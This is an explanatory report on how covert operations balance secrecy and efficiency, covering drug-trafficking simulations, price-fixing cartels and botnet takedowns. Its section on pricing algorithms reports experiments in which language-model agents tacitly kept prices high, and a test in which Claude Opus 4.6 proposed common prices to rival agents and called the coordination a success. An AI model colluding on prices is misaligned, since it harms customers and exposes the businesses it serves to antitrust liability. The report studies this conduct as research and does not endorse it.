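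Not all simulations have predicted that criminal networks move towards security after disruption. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, used Dutch police intelligence in a computer model and found that networks might become "stronger" after targeted attacks, as the remaining members reorganised more efficiently. Berlusconi suggests that such models may underestimate how hard it is to find replacements the other members trust.

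### Simulating a drug trafficking organisation

Manzi and Calderoni built a more detailed simulation to compare cautious and efficient groups under the same police pressure. They based it on Operation Beluga, an investigation of the Di Lauro clan in Naples between 2007 and 2013. Their main source was a 984-page court order, which drew on 172 seized ledgers of drug sales. The order also covers a period after police arrested eight senior members in 2010, so it contains evidence on how the clan coped.

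The simulated organisation starts with 44 members: five traffickers who buy cocaine, five packagers and 34 retailers. For five years, it buys drugs monthly, sells them daily and pays wages weekly. It recruits when it has the work and the money. It collapses if it runs out of cash or cannot fill an essential role within about a month.

In Manzi and Calderoni's simulation, a setting between 0 and 1 determines how a criminal organisation balances security and efficiency, with secure groups at 0.4, intermediate groups at 0.6 and efficient groups at 0.8. Secure groups hold less stock, buy only in favourable conditions and work with people they trust. Efficient groups accept riskier purchases, choose partners for their skill and offer higher wages. Manzi and Calderoni ran each combination of group type, police strategy and share of members arrested 1,000 times.

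Even without a major police operation, a secure group has a 10% chance each month of losing a member to a routine arrest, an intermediate group a 50% chance and an efficient group a 90% chance. A secure group that lasts all five years can therefore expect about six routine arrests, and an efficient one about 54. Yet about 85% of efficient groups survived the five years, compared with under 50% of secure ones. The efficient groups earned enough to replace the people they lost, while many secure groups failed because they earned too little.

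In the first set of experiments, police made one large wave of arrests after two years and seized the drugs the arrested members held. The wave was identical for every type of group.

| Share of members arrested | Efficient groups surviving five years | Secure groups surviving five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | under 50% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
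| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

Efficient groups did much better than secure ones after small waves of arrests, but their advantage shrank as the waves grew. When police arrested 60% of members, they destroyed nearly nine in ten groups of either type, and the two types were effectively tied. Secure groups came out two percentage points ahead, but with 1,000 runs of each type, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

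Oddly, arresting 10% of the secure groups' members cut survival by well over half, but arresting 60% cut it only slightly more. Many of these groups were apparently so close to failure that almost any shock was enough to end them. Across the simulations, about 97% of collapses happened for economic reasons, though arrests often caused the shortage of money.

In the second set of experiments, a group's visibility affected the major police operations against it. Secure groups could expect about one such operation and efficient groups about 2.5, although many collapsed before all of theirs took place. Efficient groups also tended to face their first operation earlier and to lose a larger share of their members to arrest each time. Secure groups now survived more often at every level of arrests except the lowest. Compared with the first experiments, the survival rate of efficient groups fell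 by 47% when the nominal share arrested was 10%, and by 75% when it was 40% or 60%, which implies that only about 3% of them survived the heaviest arrests.

This part of the study looks most like a demonstration of the tradeoff, but Manzi and Calderoni assumed, rather than found, that efficient groups attract more police attention. They built this into the model because efficient groups would otherwise automatically do better. Among groups that had faced a single operation, with 20% of members arrested, just over 40% of efficient groups survived, compared with fewer than 30% of secure ones. Secure groups therefore did better overall because the model sent police after them less often.

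The assumed difference in exposure is also very large. After the first year, efficient groups held an average of 8.8 kilograms of drugs and secure groups 7.0, but efficient groups faced nine times the risk of a routine arrest. If stock is a fair measure of scale, this implies an exponent of more than 9 in the hazard model. Efficient groups could tolerate that risk because a routine arrest removed one member and left the organisation running, whereas in the earlier model detection ended the operation.

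Results at the ends of the scale show that security-minded groups have an advantage in only part of the model's range. More than 95% of the most security-minded groups, with settings of 0 and 0.2, collapsed under all conditions. At the maximum efficiency setting of 1, only about 20% collapsed, even under intensive enforcement. Manzi and Calderoni left these settings out of their main comparison because the outcomes varied so little.

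Early police operations did more damage than late ones. This may be partly because young groups have fewer reserves, but the length of the simulation also contributes. The last possible operation comes in month 51, which leaves only nine months for a group to collapse before the simulation ends.

### Established groups and adaptive networks

Another model suggests a different reason to act early. *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) treats organised crime as a game in which people need partners with complementary roles. A criminal venture might need a producer, a distributor and a manager. Each receives a benefit b only if all three take part, but anyone who takes part bears a cost c, which includes the risk of detection.

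If a fraction x of the people in each role are willing to commit crimes, a person who chooses partners at random has a chance x² of finding two willing ones. Crime is then worthwhile on average when

b·x² > c, or equivalently x > √(c/b).

If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is one half. In a community where 90% of people are willing to take part, arrests that reduce the figure to 60% have no lasting effect, because crime is still profitable and others will join. If arrests reduce it to 40%, crime becomes unprofitable and the rest give up too. In a community that starts at 10%, the same cost prevents organised crime from forming.

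The simple threshold assumes that everyone can work with everyone else and that nobody misjudges the payoff. van Elteren and colleagues also allowed for some errors in judging it. In one example, established criminal organisations lasted until the cost reached about 56% of the benefit. Once they had collapsed, a modest fall in cost did not bring them back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The finding concerns how hard established organisations are to dissolve, and it does not depend on the authorities failing to notice them.

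The people in that model could not change their contacts. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents a later version in which people could change both their behaviour and their contacts. The paper calibrates the model with Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, which recorded who worked with whom and in which roles. Most people in the data had few connections, and they tended to work with people whose roles differed from their own.

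The simulations then modelled arrests, the recruitment of informants, and social programmes that connected people more widely. Many networks returned to their earlier level of crime. Arresting people who linked otherwise separate members was among the most effective strategies, but the effect wore off. In some runs, the network lost connections while crime increased, which van Elteren and colleagues call "criminal opacity amplification". The University of Amsterdam, where they work, describes the result as smaller, more specialised groups that are harder to see and sometimes temporarily more active.

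If real networks respond this way, police pressure can make an operation less visible without making it less productive, contrary to the usual tradeoff. But the Dutch data provided only the starting structure, and the arrests and their consequences were simulated. The model also leaves out investigators' searches and treats a network with fewer ties as less visible, which is plausible when police follow contacts from one suspect to the next but less so when they find groups through customers or seizures.

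The network Berlusconi studied became sparser after the arrest, as this model would predict, but its drug shipments fell. That fall may be compatible with the model, since the simulated outcomes varied widely, but it does not support the more surprising claim that disruption can increase activity.

### Corruption, violence and large organisations

Some illegal organisations are large, well known and long-lived. The Di Lauro clan, on which Manzi and Calderoni based their simulation, controlled territory in northern Naples in the early 2000s and became a dominant force in the local drug market. During Operation Beluga, it ran two open-air drug markets. In May 2010, its revenue was about €2.7 million, or about €32 million a year at that rate, and its profit margin was 32%.

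The clan addressed several of the problems Reuter described. It paid traffickers and packagers a fixed weekly wage and gave retailers 18% of their sales. It paid the families of arrested retailers €200 to €250 a week, and those of members imprisoned for homicide €3,000 to €4,000. These payments gave prisoners a reason to stay loyal when police offered them leniency. The clan also bribed public officials.

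Corruption makes the authorities less likely to stop an operation they have noticed, so a business that has bought protection can be conspicuous with less risk. A police force with sole authority over a market could sell one business a monopoly and use the law against its competitors. Reuter thought bookmaking in Miami worked much this way around 1950, although criminals rather than the police took the initiative there.

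Such protection is harder to buy when several agencies can investigate. In 1950, only the city police enforced gambling laws in New York. By 1970, the FBI, the federal tax authority and a state commission could do so too. If corrupt police drive out a favoured business's competitors, the competitors have a motive to inform another agency and useful information to give it. The favoured business also becomes an obvious target for honest investigators. Corruption may therefore keep illegal businesses small where enforcement is divided, because corrupt officers try not to draw attention to themselves.

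Violence can also support a large organisation by driving out competitors and discouraging witnesses. It works best when the victims are easy to find. Bars that sold illegal alcohol in 1920s Chicago had fixed addresses, and numbers sellers had to meet their customers in person. A gang would have had much more trouble finding every bookmaker who took bets by telephone. Once a gang has won control, its reputation can deter competitors and witnesses, reducing its need to pay armed men.

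But a reputation for violence also attracts the police. Reuter noted that federal task forces against organised crime measured their success by the number and seniority of the Mafia members they convicted. The Mafia had generally accommodated newer gangs in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods instead of fighting them, and he suggested that fear of the police response to a large gang war was one possible reason.

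These cases are exceptions to the idea that a hunted organisation must stay small, but the Di Lauro clan was resilient even though everyone in the neighbourhood could find its markets. Court records list 66 people in its drug operation in 2010, far fewer than a legal distributor covering a region might employ. To manage even that many people, the clan kept ledgers of what each dealer sold, and these later became evidence against it.

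## Price-fixing cartels and pricing algorithms

A price-fixing cartel is a group of rival companies that secretly agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Because the companies operate openly, the tradeoff concerns coordination more than size. Closer coordination can let them charge more, but it may also leave more evidence.

### Agreeing, monitoring and punishing

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of many cartels. Cartel members have to agree on prices and on how to divide sales, stop each other from cheating, and keep other companies out of the market. Cheating is tempting because a company that secretly undercuts the agreed price can take its partners' customers.

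In a simple model, n equal companies share a monopoly profit. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything more. If δ is the value today of a dollar due next period, a company does better by keeping to the agreement when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two companies and 0.9 for ten, so a larger cartel needs more patient members. Slow monitoring also raises the threshold. If a company can cheat for two periods before its partner notices, the two-company threshold rises to about 0.71.

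Successful cartels monitor their members, for example by having them regularly report sales to each other. They can punish cheats with a price war, but this is expensive for everyone. Many leave policy to executives and routine negotiations to lower-level managers, which increases the number of people who know about the cartel. Levenstein and Suslow found that the average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Some of the samples behind that average contained only cartels that prosecutors had pursued.

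Cartel members usually have to communicate to agree on prices, monitor each other and punish cheating, and their messages and meetings can become evidence. *Towards a Typology of Collusive Industrial Networks* (Pressey, Vanharanta and Gilchrist) describes a cartel of four flat-glass manufacturers that operated in Europe from 2003 to 2005. The companies coordinated their price rises so closely that customers noticed prices rising in parallel and complained. European Commission inspectors then made unannounced visits and found records of the agreement, including one manager's handwritten notes of "marketing meetings".

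In a synthetic rubber cartel, by contrast, members dealt with each other only in pairs, and the authorities found it harder to unravel. Pressey and colleagues thought this secrecy also made the cartel easier to manage, contrary to the usual tradeoff between secrecy and efficiency. But they chose their four cartels as illustrations, and the authorities had caught all of them.

Ponce and Roldán (2016), in *How a cartel operates*, found signs of a tradeoff. They used Commission records to work out who attended which meetings of a cartel in graphite electrodes, the carbon columns that heat some steel furnaces. The members had relatively few contacts, and they suggest that secrecy may have limited how well the cartel worked. The cartel still raised prices by about 45% on average between roughly 1992 and 1998. The number of contacts might also look low because the Commission never discovered some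 meetings.

### Three conspiracies in heavy electrical equipment

Baker and Faulkner's *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), a prominent study of how secrecy shapes cartels, concerns American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, including General Electric and Westinghouse. According to TIME's *Corporations*, their executives met at conventions, hotels and resorts to fix prices and decide whose turn it was to submit the lowest bid. The charges covered about $7 billion in sales over seven years. In 1961 a federal judge sentenced 29 companies and 44 executives, and sent seven of the executives to jail.

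Baker and Faulkner used archival records to reconstruct who communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear (equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits), transformers and turbines. As openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* explains, theories of lawful organisations predict that central control is most efficient for routine work and decentralisation for complex work. The conspiracies showed the opposite pattern. Those for switchgear and transformers, which were comparatively simple to price, were decentralised, while the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised.

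Turbines were hard to price because they varied. A federal court noted in *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co.* (1965) that they came in many sizes and types, had long specifications and generally took two to three years to build. Conspirators could not settle such sales with a simple rota, so senior executives had to take part more directly. For the simpler products, lower-level managers could follow a routine while their superiors kept some distance. Baker and Faulkner concluded that concealment shaped the networks more than efficiency did, but that a complex product forced the conspirators to communicate in ways they might otherwise have avoided.

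The structure also affected who was found guilty. Being at the centre of a conspiracy increased the risk most, followed by belonging to a decentralised conspiracy, and then by being a top executive in the turbine conspiracy and being a middle manager. Centralisation therefore seems to have protected most of the turbine conspirators while exposing their leaders.

However, convictions are an imperfect measure of exposure. Some executives testified against their colleagues in return for immunity, and the judge said the government had been unable to gather enough evidence against the "highest echelons". Who was convicted may partly depend on whom the witnesses had met and were willing to name.

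Other researchers have questioned what the networks show. Each network contained between 23.3% and 35.5% of its possible ties, which Baker and Faulkner took as evidence that covert networks need not be sparse. But Oliver (2014), in *Covert networks: structures, processes and types*, points out that researchers have no agreed standard for "sparse". Pressey and colleagues object that Baker and Faulkner's categories cannot distinguish a meeting of all the members from scattered phone calls between pairs, although the two leave very different evidence. Three conspiracies in one industry are also too few to separate the effect of a complex product from the effects of other differences between the conspiracies.

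### Confessions and suspicious prices

The electrical investigation began when a customer, the federal power producer Tennessee Valley Authority, became suspicious of a series of almost identical bids and told the Justice Department. In October 1959, while the department was investigating, a court in an unrelated case sentenced four Ohio businessmen to jail for antitrust offences. TIME reported that this frightened the electrical executives, some of whom then agreed to testify.

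Under modern leniency programmes, the first cartel member to confess can receive immunity or a much smaller fine, while those who confess later get less or nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to confess before the others do. But a company that is making money and sees no danger of discovery has little reason to come forward, so these programmes are likely to miss stable, profitable cartels unless the authorities can also find cartels in other ways.

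One way to detect a cartel is to screen prices and bids for patterns that competition rarely produces, such as identical bids, competitors who take turns to win, or prices that hardly move when costs change. Screening does not require a confession, but it can miss a cartel that raises prices gradually or has operated for so long that analysts have no competitive period for comparison.

Screening also produces false alarms, because companies with similar costs often change their prices together. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the others. It will flag 16 markets with cartels and 49 without, so about three-quarters of its alarms will be false. This is why authorities usually need documents or witnesses as well.

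### High prices without messages

Software can now set prices without human managers, which makes it a useful test of whether automation lets companies coordinate without leaving the usual evidence. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning could learn to charge more than the competitive price. A Q-learning program tries different prices, records the resulting profits and gradually favours the prices that earn the most over time. Two such programs learned to respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices, although nobody had told them to collude.

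Critics doubted this would happen in real markets, since the programs needed long and expensive training and competitors could exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models, which need no such training, would do the same. In each run, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion.

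The competitive benchmark was the price at which neither company could gain by changing its own price alone. In this experiment's market, if each unit costs 1, that price is about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93 and earn roughly 50% more profit than the two companies would together at the competitive price.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both but were substantially higher under the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's.

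Fish and colleagues looked at how the agents responded to each other, because high prices alone could mean that the agents were bad at finding the competitive price. On average, when one agent cut its price, the other also charged less for several periods, and the response gradually faded. The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about retaliation contributed to the high prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

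Language models can coordinate on more than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when agents chose how much of several products to sell, they divided the market between themselves.

The most serious objection is that real competitors differ from one another more than the agents in these experiments do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents' planning horizons, their access to competitors' past prices, the software they used and the number of sellers. Most of the agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

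| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
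| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, as did having four or more sellers. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. But Fish and colleagues report that their results held when competitors used different pricing agents, so the effect of such differences seems to depend on how the agents differ.

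Connor found a median overcharge of 25% across 674 estimates from real cartels in *Price-Fixing Overcharges*. Two matched agents therefore came close to the effect of a typical known cartel, though in a laboratory market where the competitive price was known precisely. Evidence from real markets is thinner. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that algorithmic pricing increased profit margins only where all local competitors adopted it. This is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but it does not show how the software reached its prices.

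### Detected but hard to prosecute

If independent pricing agents reach high prices in this way, investigators will find no meetings or messages between competitors. The agents also remove potential witnesses. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* stresses how much human cartels rely on subordinates for everyday work. Those subordinates can confess, but a manager who installed pricing software in good faith may have nothing to confess, in which case offering leniency would be of little use.

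The prices remain visible to customers and regulators, and screening works the same way whether people or software set them. The companies may also keep the agents' instructions, notes and price histories. Investigators who obtain the software can rerun a decision under different conditions, as Fish and colleagues did, which is impossible with human conspirators.

Agents that can send messages may leave much more direct evidence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business. Claude proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". Companies using such agents might not know about a price-fixing arrangement, but anyone reading the logs could find it.

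An authority that detects high prices may still have no case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors. *Concerted Actions* notes that price-fixing agreements can lead to civil and criminal prosecution. But companies can also keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other. According to *Conscious Parallelism* (2006), courts still largely required an agreement in the conventional sense. *Collusion Competition* (2021) argues that a later case about the pigment titanium dioxide, *Valspar v. DuPont*, made cartels harder to prove.

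An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. American authorities have also pursued companies over data they share through software. Keppo and colleagues note that the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing as a means of coordination. Their experiments give some support to that approach, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less access to price data.

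The hardest case is when companies choose their software independently, share no private data and never ask it to collude. Customers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, yet prosecutors may be unable to identify an agreement. As of 2026, the Justice Department was urging companies to take responsibility for their pricing software before such a case arose. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior department official, as saying in a speech that year that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company could not claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understood how its pricing technology worked.

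## Botnets and their takedown

A botnet automates away nearly all the people a covert operation would otherwise need, a larger share than pricing software removes from a price-fixing conspiracy. One operator can command thousands or millions of devices that need no wages and cannot become informants. Botnets are therefore a good historical test of whether automation lets a covert actor grow and still escape the authorities.

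### From infection to income

Botnet operators first have to infect devices. Some exploit old flaws in routers that manufacturers no longer update, and others hide their code in ordinary apps. Some devices already contain malware when customers buy them. In November 2026, Google and several partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. According to the security journalist Brian Krebs, in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), investigators concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself.

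An infected streaming box still plays films, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Any evidence the owner sees is usually indirect. For example, service providers may flag or block a household's traffic because of what strangers have done through its connection (Google, 2026).

An infected device then needs instructions, so it usually looks up a domain name to find the address of a command server and connects to it. Few households would notice that connection, but network operators can. Lumen, a company that runs part of the internet's backbone, searches its traffic for unusual clusters. If many routers of the same make start contacting one server, Lumen's researchers investigate, and they often notice a botnet as soon as its command server comes online.

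Detecting a botnet is correlated detection on a very large scale. One router contacting an unfamiliar server is weak evidence of infection. However, all the devices in a botnet run similar software and have to reach the same few servers, so a defender who identifies a command server can list the devices that contact it. Operators who switch to a new domain name also leave records that defenders can use. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) used archived DNS lookups to connect old domains with new ones that had pointed to the same server.

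Finally, the operator has to make money, for example by sending spam, stealing bank passwords, faking clicks on adverts or renting the devices to other criminals. At this stage the botnet affects outsiders, who may complain. The target of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods it with traffic, notices at once. But when criminals use hijacked home connections to try to break into a company's accounts, the company may see only a few odd logins.

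Even a low volume of login activity can be enough to expose a botnet. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes an investigation that began this way. The investigators examined a hijacked network device with the customer's permission, which led them to the botnet's command server and the operator's working files.

### Central and peer-to-peer control

A central command server is an obvious target for defenders, so some operators use peer-to-peer control, in which infected devices pass orders to one another. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared twelve versions of such botnets, some of which had been active for years.

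Central control delivers commands faster than peer-to-peer control. Devices in Aisuru, a botnet behind record-breaking DDoS attacks in 2025 and 2026, keep a connection open while they wait for the next command, according to *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* by the security company Bitsight. In most of the peer-to-peer botnets, devices contacted their neighbours at set intervals, from 30 seconds in Waledac to 40 minutes in Sality. A command that had to pass through five Sality devices could therefore take more than three hours. The delay hardly matters to an operator distributing malware, but it would matter to a customer who has paid to knock a website offline.

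A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to find, but researchers can observe it from inside. Its devices have to cooperate with unknown machines and cannot reliably verify their identity, so a researcher's computer can join. Rossow and colleagues used two methods. A crawler requested a list of neighbours from each device it could reach, then contacted those neighbours. A sensor posed as an ordinary member and counted the devices that contacted it. The table gives the number of internet addresses each method found in 24 hours in November 2012.

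| Botnet | Found by the crawler | Contacted the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sality (larger of two networks) | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess (largest network) | 350,436 | 443,039 |

A researcher who only crawled Sality would have missed almost 98% of the addresses that the sensor recorded. Addresses are also an unreliable measure of the number of devices, because a home connection's address can change. Each device in Zeus had a unique identifier, and over a day the number of identifiers levelled off near 140,000 while the number of addresses kept rising. Estimates of botnet size are still very uncertain. Akamai, which helps websites withstand attacks, estimated that Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, had between 1 million and 4 million devices.

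Defenders often try to disable a botnet by sinkholing it, or redirecting the infected devices to a server that the defenders control. If the botnet has central control, taking over its domain names may be enough. Nadji and colleagues examined 45 active botnets in April 2013 and found that 42 had no backup if their central control failed. Of the four peer-to-peer families active in late 2012, Kelihos and ZeroAccess had weaknesses that defenders could use, while Sality and Zeus were highly resistant to sinkholing, though all four were open to at least one kind of countermeasure.

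The ZeroAccess botnet was fairly easy to sinkhole, yet it had been running for more than three years, longer than most. Rossow and colleagues concluded that resilience alone could not explain how long these botnets lasted. Some may have survived simply because nobody had seriously tried to stop them.

Nadji and colleagues suggest that most botnet operators preferred central control because it is much easier to build and manage. These operators gave up some resilience for efficiency, which is different from giving up secrecy for efficiency.

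Central control did not guarantee a complete takedown, however. In September 2011, lookups of the domains named in a court order against Kelihos stopped immediately, but the malware had a peer-to-peer backup and new versions soon appeared. A year later, Microsoft took over 3322.org, a domain that the Nitol botnet used, and redirected the parts it considered malicious. Other malware domains that pointed to related servers received about 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had redirected. Lookups are only a rough guide to the number of infected devices, but the takedown clearly missed a great deal.

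Operators can also respond to a takedown by moving to other hosts. When McColo, a hosting company that knowingly served botnets, went offline, spam fell by as much as two-thirds, then returned to its earlier level as operators found new hosts. This is called displacement, where illegal activity moves to other places, platforms or groups after enforcement.

### What recent takedowns achieved

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, and became a service that organised criminals used to break into computers. Its takedown followed a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Eurojust announced in *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (January 2021) that investigators had taken control of Emotet's infrastructure, which consisted of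 several hundred servers.

Police disabled the Emotet botnet from inside and redirected victims' machines to police-controlled servers, as The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* describes. Ukrainian police also identified two suspects, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Although this was about as complete as takedowns get, Emotet was active again about ten months later.

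A much smaller botnet may have lasted far longer. The websites Anyproxy and 5socks sold access to hijacked routers as residential proxies, home internet connections that customers use to disguise where their traffic comes from. The 5socks site carried the slogan "Working since 2004!" and advertised more than 7,000 proxies. According to the Justice Department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* (2025), the operators are believed to have earned more than $46 million.

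Lumen could see only about 1,000 of the botnet's devices in an average week. Popular security tools flagged only about 10% of them as malicious. A Polish security team drew attention to the operation in 2023, and Lumen then tracked it for a year. In May 2025, the FBI seized both domain names, foreign police disabled the botnet, and American prosecutors charged three Russians and a Kazakhstani.

Aisuru was far more conspicuous. Researchers first identified it in August 2024, and it had spread to at least 700,000 devices by October 2025, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2025). In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) estimates that the four botnets included more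 than three million devices, mostly equipment such as webcams, video recorders and routers. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German authorities pursued the operators.

The effect of this takedown is unusually clear because Bitsight was recording Aisuru's attack commands at the time. The operators issued about 1,559 commands a day in the three weeks before the takedown, and the number fell to zero on 19 March. Bitsight reports a three-week blackout. After it regained its view of the botnet on 15 April, the average was 521 a day, about a third of the earlier rate. Bitsight needed a new malware sample to find the botnet again, so it may have missed some attacks in between.

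The operators tried 123 new server addresses in the week of 24 March, but later ran the botnet from roughly one server at a time. By July, Bitsight no longer saw any attack commands, and the operators had turned to installing proxy software on the devices.

Disrupting one botnet for months does not necessarily reduce DDoS attacks overall, because customers can hire another. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) studied an international campaign against DDoS-for-hire websites that began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

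Large proxy networks have instead recovered by trading with each other. In January 2026, Google took legal action against IPIDEA, a Chinese network that may have been the largest of its kind. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reported that this removed millions of devices but impaired only part of the infrastructure. Lumen found that IPIDEA was working again within hours. Its traffic fell by about a third and its pool of infected devices by a quarter for months, but by early July it was larger than before, with close to ten million addresses a day.

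One of the networks connected to IPIDEA was NetNut, operated by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. The founder of Synthient, which tracks proxy services, told Krebs that NetNut had become much more popular after the action against IPIDEA (*FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, 2026). In June 2026, three security firms published evidence linking NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet. About two weeks after the evidence came out, the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains.

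Google expected that takedown to affect other proxy services, but warned that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. This makes each network more resilient, but it also means that several networks can depend on the same source of devices. When Google disrupted IPIDEA, Popa lost about 15% of its devices and never fully recovered them. The takedown of XCPE in November was likely to cut that botnet's access to more than ten million other devices, because Videostrong had also let criminal partners install their malware through its boxes.

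### Noisy and quiet botnets

The known cases do not show that botnets with quiet uses are smaller than those that send spam or flood websites. The quiet ones should be smaller if avoiding attention required operators to limit their scale.

| Botnet | Main use | Size | Known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | Spam | One of the world's largest spam botnets | At least 2007 to 2012 |
| Aisuru | DDoS attacks | At least 700,000 devices | Identified in 2024, diminished after March 2026 |
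| 5socks | Proxy rental | About 1,000 devices a week | 2004 to 2025, according to its operators |
| Popa | Proxy rental | At least 2 million devices | Disrupted in July 2026 |
| IPIDEA | Proxy rental | Close to 10 million addresses a day | Disrupted in January 2026, larger by July |

Lumen counted nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 malicious proxy botnets, more than 20 of which regularly exceeded 100,000 addresses. A botnet's size seems to depend mostly on what its operators sell. Operators of small networks sell a choice of location, such as a router in a particular city. NSOCKS, for example, had about 35,000 devices a day in 180 countries, according to Lumen. Operators of large networks sell cheap traffic in bulk, so they want as many devices as possible.

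Espionage botnets can be much smaller. The security company Avertium describes one that the hacking group Volt Typhoon built from hundreds of American routers. Spies have fewer targets than spammers, so a small network may be all they need. TechRadar's *Google takes down telecom hackers using Sheets and SaaS apps* reported that a suspected Chinese group spying on telecommunications companies and governments reached 53 organisations in 42 countries from 2023, though this was an intrusion campaign and not a botnet. Google had tracked the group since 2017 but disrupted the campaign only in February 2026, according to its report *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026).

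Spies can also hide among the customers of a large network. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers, including espionage groups, using suspected NetNut connections. A small covert operation can therefore use a larger network than it could easily build itself, but it shares the risk that investigators will seize that network.

Whether quiet botnets last longer is harder to establish. For most proxy botnets, outsiders know when researchers first noticed them but not when they started. The best example of a long-lived quiet botnet is 5socks, but its founding date comes from an advertisement on a site that also claimed seven times as many proxies as Lumen could see. Noisy botnets can last for years too. *Master of Puppets* (2015) analyses the command servers of Cutwail, which sent spam on a huge scale between 2007 and 2012.

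By October 2025, Aisuru's operators had reworked the botnet to rent out its devices, which Krebs on Security described as more lucrative and sustainable than launching DDoS attacks. If that is right, the operators could earn more and be harder to detect. But Bitsight recorded only DDoS commands from Aisuru between February and June 2026. Bitsight believes the same people may have run another botnet, Kimwolf, and moved the rental business there.

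A very large botnet can also leave traces unrelated to its purpose. In February 2026, Kimwolf's operators began relying on I2P, an anonymous communication network, to protect their command servers. According to Krebs on Security, the botnet was so large that it disrupted I2P, and the network's ordinary users reported the problem. Kimwolf had grown by exploiting a weakness in residential proxy services. After Synthient described it in January, dozens of providers fixed the weakness, which helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces.

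### Visible operations that defenders could not stop

Botnets have been both automated and very large for about two decades, so an operation that others are trying to find and stop does not always have to stay small. But most of the large botnets were not strictly hidden, and knowing that they existed was often not enough to stop them. Researchers were counting Sality's devices, recording Aisuru's commands and mapping IPIDEA's servers while the operators kept working.

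Jurisdiction was one obstacle to takedowns. Lumen attributes about half of the malicious proxy botnets it tracks to Chinese operators. About a month after Google's action against IPIDEA, the operators of another network, G3Proxy, moved its command servers from mostly American hosting to China. Operators within reach of the police risk arrest. Krebs on Security reported that in May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man they suspected of running Kimwolf, three months after Krebs had named him publicly.

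Another obstacle is the number of infected devices. Seizing a command server leaves the malware on the devices, so an operator who regains contact may not have to start again. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that American authorities removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers in November 2026. Doing the same for millions of cheap TV boxes in dozens of countries would be much harder.

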